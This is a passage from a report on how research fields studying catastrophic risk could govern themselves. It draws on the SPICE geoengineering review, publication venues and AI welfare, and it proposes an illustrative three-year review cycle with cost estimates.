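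The panel met on 15 June 2011. Its members were two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an adviser to an environmental group. Stelzer (2020) lists the panel's five criteria in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment*. The panel found that the test was safe and legal, which met the first two. It wanted more work on the other three: explaining the project's purpose, describing its possible uses and effects, and finding out what other people thought of it.

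The panel called this result "pass pending", and people understood the phrase differently. *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) reports interviews with five people who had been at the review. One panel member believed the scientists thought they had passed and only had to supply some paperwork, whereas the panel still meant to judge whether that work was good enough. In September two of the universities and a research council announced that the test would probably take place within months. Twelve days later an international coalition of campaign groups objected in a public letter to the energy secretary.

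The funders postponed the test while the team consulted campaigners, scientists and others. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports that most of them agreed the balloon posed no direct danger to the environment but worried about its purpose. One said the trial "was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". The interviewees were not a representative sample, and Matthew Watson, a co-author of the paper, led SPICE. But the interviewees' answers help to explain why a safety assessment had not settled the argument.

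Watson cancelled the test in May 2012. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, he cited the lack of an international agreement on how to govern such research and a patent application that two members of the team had filed for a related delivery system before the project began. The other members had learned of the application only about a year into the project. None of the panel's five criteria covered who might profit from the technology. Hugh Hunt, another member of the team, said in The Engineer's *cancellation for field study in climate change project* that almost all the rest of SPICE was going ahead.

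The review's contribution to the decision is difficult to judge. University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, a statement about the impact of Owen's research, quotes the funder's view that the team cancelled the test partly in response to the review. Exeter had an interest in showing that the research had influence. The panel never met again, so it made no final judgement. The review deserves some credit for the delay, but the patent and the public opposition might have ended the test without it.

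Exeter lists three grants for Owen's work on a pilot, the framework and its use in geoengineering, worth £131,469 in total, excluding the time of the panel and the scientists. Watson found the process exhausting but also called it fair and rigorous. The main funder adopted the framework as policy in 2013, with its dimensions reworded as "anticipate", "reflect", "engage" and "act", but that doesn't show that the researchers it covers work any differently.

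Stelzer draws the opposite lesson from SPICE, that wide participation can set research back. People who join a consultation may not agree on what the problem is, and the most powerful may dominate. Stelzer would rather have experts carry out the ethical analysis and recommend what to do. That would be quicker, and experts are the right people to judge whether a balloon is safe, but expertise alone can't answer whether anyone should develop a way to cool the planet. Stelzer also blames the consultation for a petition against the test, but the campaigners' letter came within two weeks of the announcement, before most of the consultation.

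A stage gate needs clearer rules than this one had. The panel should be able to say only "go ahead", "stop" or "not yet", and "not yet" should come with a date for the next meeting. Nobody should announce the experiment before the panel says "go ahead". The panel should also ask at the start who holds patents or could otherwise make money from the result.

### Conferences, a journal and shared assessments

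A stage gate reviews one project at a time. Jehn and colleagues propose bringing the scattered field together through new conferences, regular assessment reports like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and possibly a journal. They don't give costs for any of these, and the journal is the only one they give arguments against.

Conferences on existential and global catastrophic risk take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States. Holding some elsewhere would let people attend who can't easily travel to either country. But a three-day meeting of 200 people takes 600 person-days, not counting travel, and in a small field many of them already know one another. Running a session at an existing conference on disaster management or public health may take less time, and members of the field would also meet people outside their usual circle.

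*Futures* comes closest to serving the field, but it covers a much wider range of subjects and charges readers for access. Jehn and colleagues would prefer a journal that is free for both authors and readers. They concede that the field may be too small for one, or may do better to publish in other fields' journals and build connections there. The field produces only about 150 documents a year, so a journal that attracted a quarter of them would publish fewer than 40, or about four for each of the field's ten topics. Its editors would soon run out of reviewers who did not know the authors. A field can also drift from its original course even with its own journal, as psychology's growing share of *Cognitive Science* shows. Jehn and colleagues also suggest a curated list of preprints, which would make papers easier to find without taking them away from other journals.

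A journal or conference can set rules for everyone who wants to publish in it. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) gives the example of NeurIPS, which in 2020 began asking authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Many community laboratories, where people do biology outside universities, make members agree to a code of ethics. Such rules take little effort, but they affect only the people who can choose what to work on. Sundaram points out that a doctoral student in the natural sciences usually has to follow the supervisor's research plans, as Fisher's student did until someone questioned the choice of material.

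Jehn and colleagues admire the IPCC because its reports helped climate scientists agree on the evidence and influence policy. The latest round of reports took about eight years and more than 700 authors, and governments approved the summaries line by line. A field with 1,105 relevant documents doesn't need anything on that scale. The IPCC is influential mainly because governments set it up and approve its conclusions, which the field couldn't copy. Approval by consensus also has a drawback for research on extreme risks, because unusual claims are the most likely to be dropped.

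A small version would still be useful. Jehn and colleagues needed only nine people for their review, and a later team could reuse their code to update it with much less effort. The new edition should list what has changed since the last one and print disagreements beside the main text. For AI, it could refer readers to the *International AI Safety Report* and concentrate on neglected subjects such as ecological collapse.

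### Learning from AI safety before a new field grows

All these arrangements are easier to set up while a field is small, as AI welfare is now. AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own and how people should treat them if they do. On a forum for effective altruists, guneyulasturker, who was planning an organisation to build the AI welfare field, asked what mistakes people in AI safety had made as that field grew.

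The question came with one answer, that AI safety's training and recruitment had concentrated too much on producing researchers. A commenter added that people in both fields assume any sufficiently capable AI will be like an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Animals evolved these traits because they had to survive to reproduce, which AI systems did not have to do. The commenter thought both fields had neglected other designs, which might be safer and perhaps incapable of suffering.

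Two opinions from a forum are weak evidence, and other people in AI safety might name quite different mistakes. But asking the question took almost no effort, and a funder could act on both answers now. It could reserve some training places for people who want to work in policy, management or communication, and pay for one project on AI systems that don't resemble animals.

Waiting would make such changes harder, because newcomers to a fast-growing field soon outnumber the people who shaped it. The founders could write down their main assumptions, with a reason for each and a date for checking it. Later members would then know which parts of the field the founders had chosen, and why.

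### An illustrative review cycle

The following three-year cycle is an illustration for an imaginary field of about 1,000 people. No field has tested it, and the figures are rough guesses meant to show the scale of the work.

| Task | When | How the time adds up | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the map of publications and authors | Every year | 20 days a year | 60 |
| Answer criticism in writing | Every year | 20 replies a year, with half a day to write each one and half a day for the critic's response | 60 |
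| Survey members | Year 1 | 500 people for 20 minutes (22 days), plus 48 days to design it, follow up non-responders and analyse the results | 70 |
| Scan for neglected issues | Year 1 | 25 people for three days, plus 15 days to organise it | 90 |
| Place an outsider in two research centres | Years 1 and 2 | Two visits of 60 days, plus two days from each of ten researchers | 140 |
| Hold the panel review | Year 2 | Six people working half-time for four months | 220 |
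| Check that decisions were carried out | 6 and 12 months after the panel reports | Ten days each time | 20 |
| Total | | | 660 |

A field of 1,000 people working 220 days a year has 660,000 person-days over three years, so the cycle uses 0.1% of the field's time. At £400 a day, it would cost £264,000. A field with less money could cut the visits to research centres first, because the evidence for them is weak and they account for about a fifth of the total.

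How often a field should review itself depends on how fast it is growing. If nobody leaves, half of its members will be new after one doubling time, so if it reviews itself at least that often, those who joined since the last review will never be a majority. The number of documents on existential and global catastrophic risk doubles roughly every three years, which suits a three-year review cycle. The headcount of AI safety organisations has been doubling about every two years, so they would need a shorter cycle.

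Checking on decisions needs the fewest resources of any task, and sponsors are most likely to forget it. When the panel reports, each person responsible for a decision should agree on what would count as carrying it out and what would show that it had worked.

| Decision | Person responsible | Proof that it happened | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a strong criticism of the field to the main introductory course | Course director | The published syllabus | Students can explain the criticism in their own words |
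| Reserve 5% of a fund for approaches that nobody supports | Fund manager | The list of grants | Researchers elsewhere use a result from one of them within three years |
| Stop citing a discredited estimate | Heads of research centres | A sample of 30 new papers | The papers cite a better estimate or admit that none exists |

Someone from outside the field should check whether each decision was carried out and ask for proof, because people tend to count a decision as done once they have started on it. The checker then publishes one of four results for each decision: done, late, changed for a stated reason, or dropped.

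Suppose the panel makes 12 recommendations, the people responsible accept eight, and the checker finds proof that they carried out three. Each completed change has then taken 220 person-days, and the sponsor can ask whether the three changes were worth that time. If they weren't, the next cycle should leave out the most time-consuming task that contributed to none of them.
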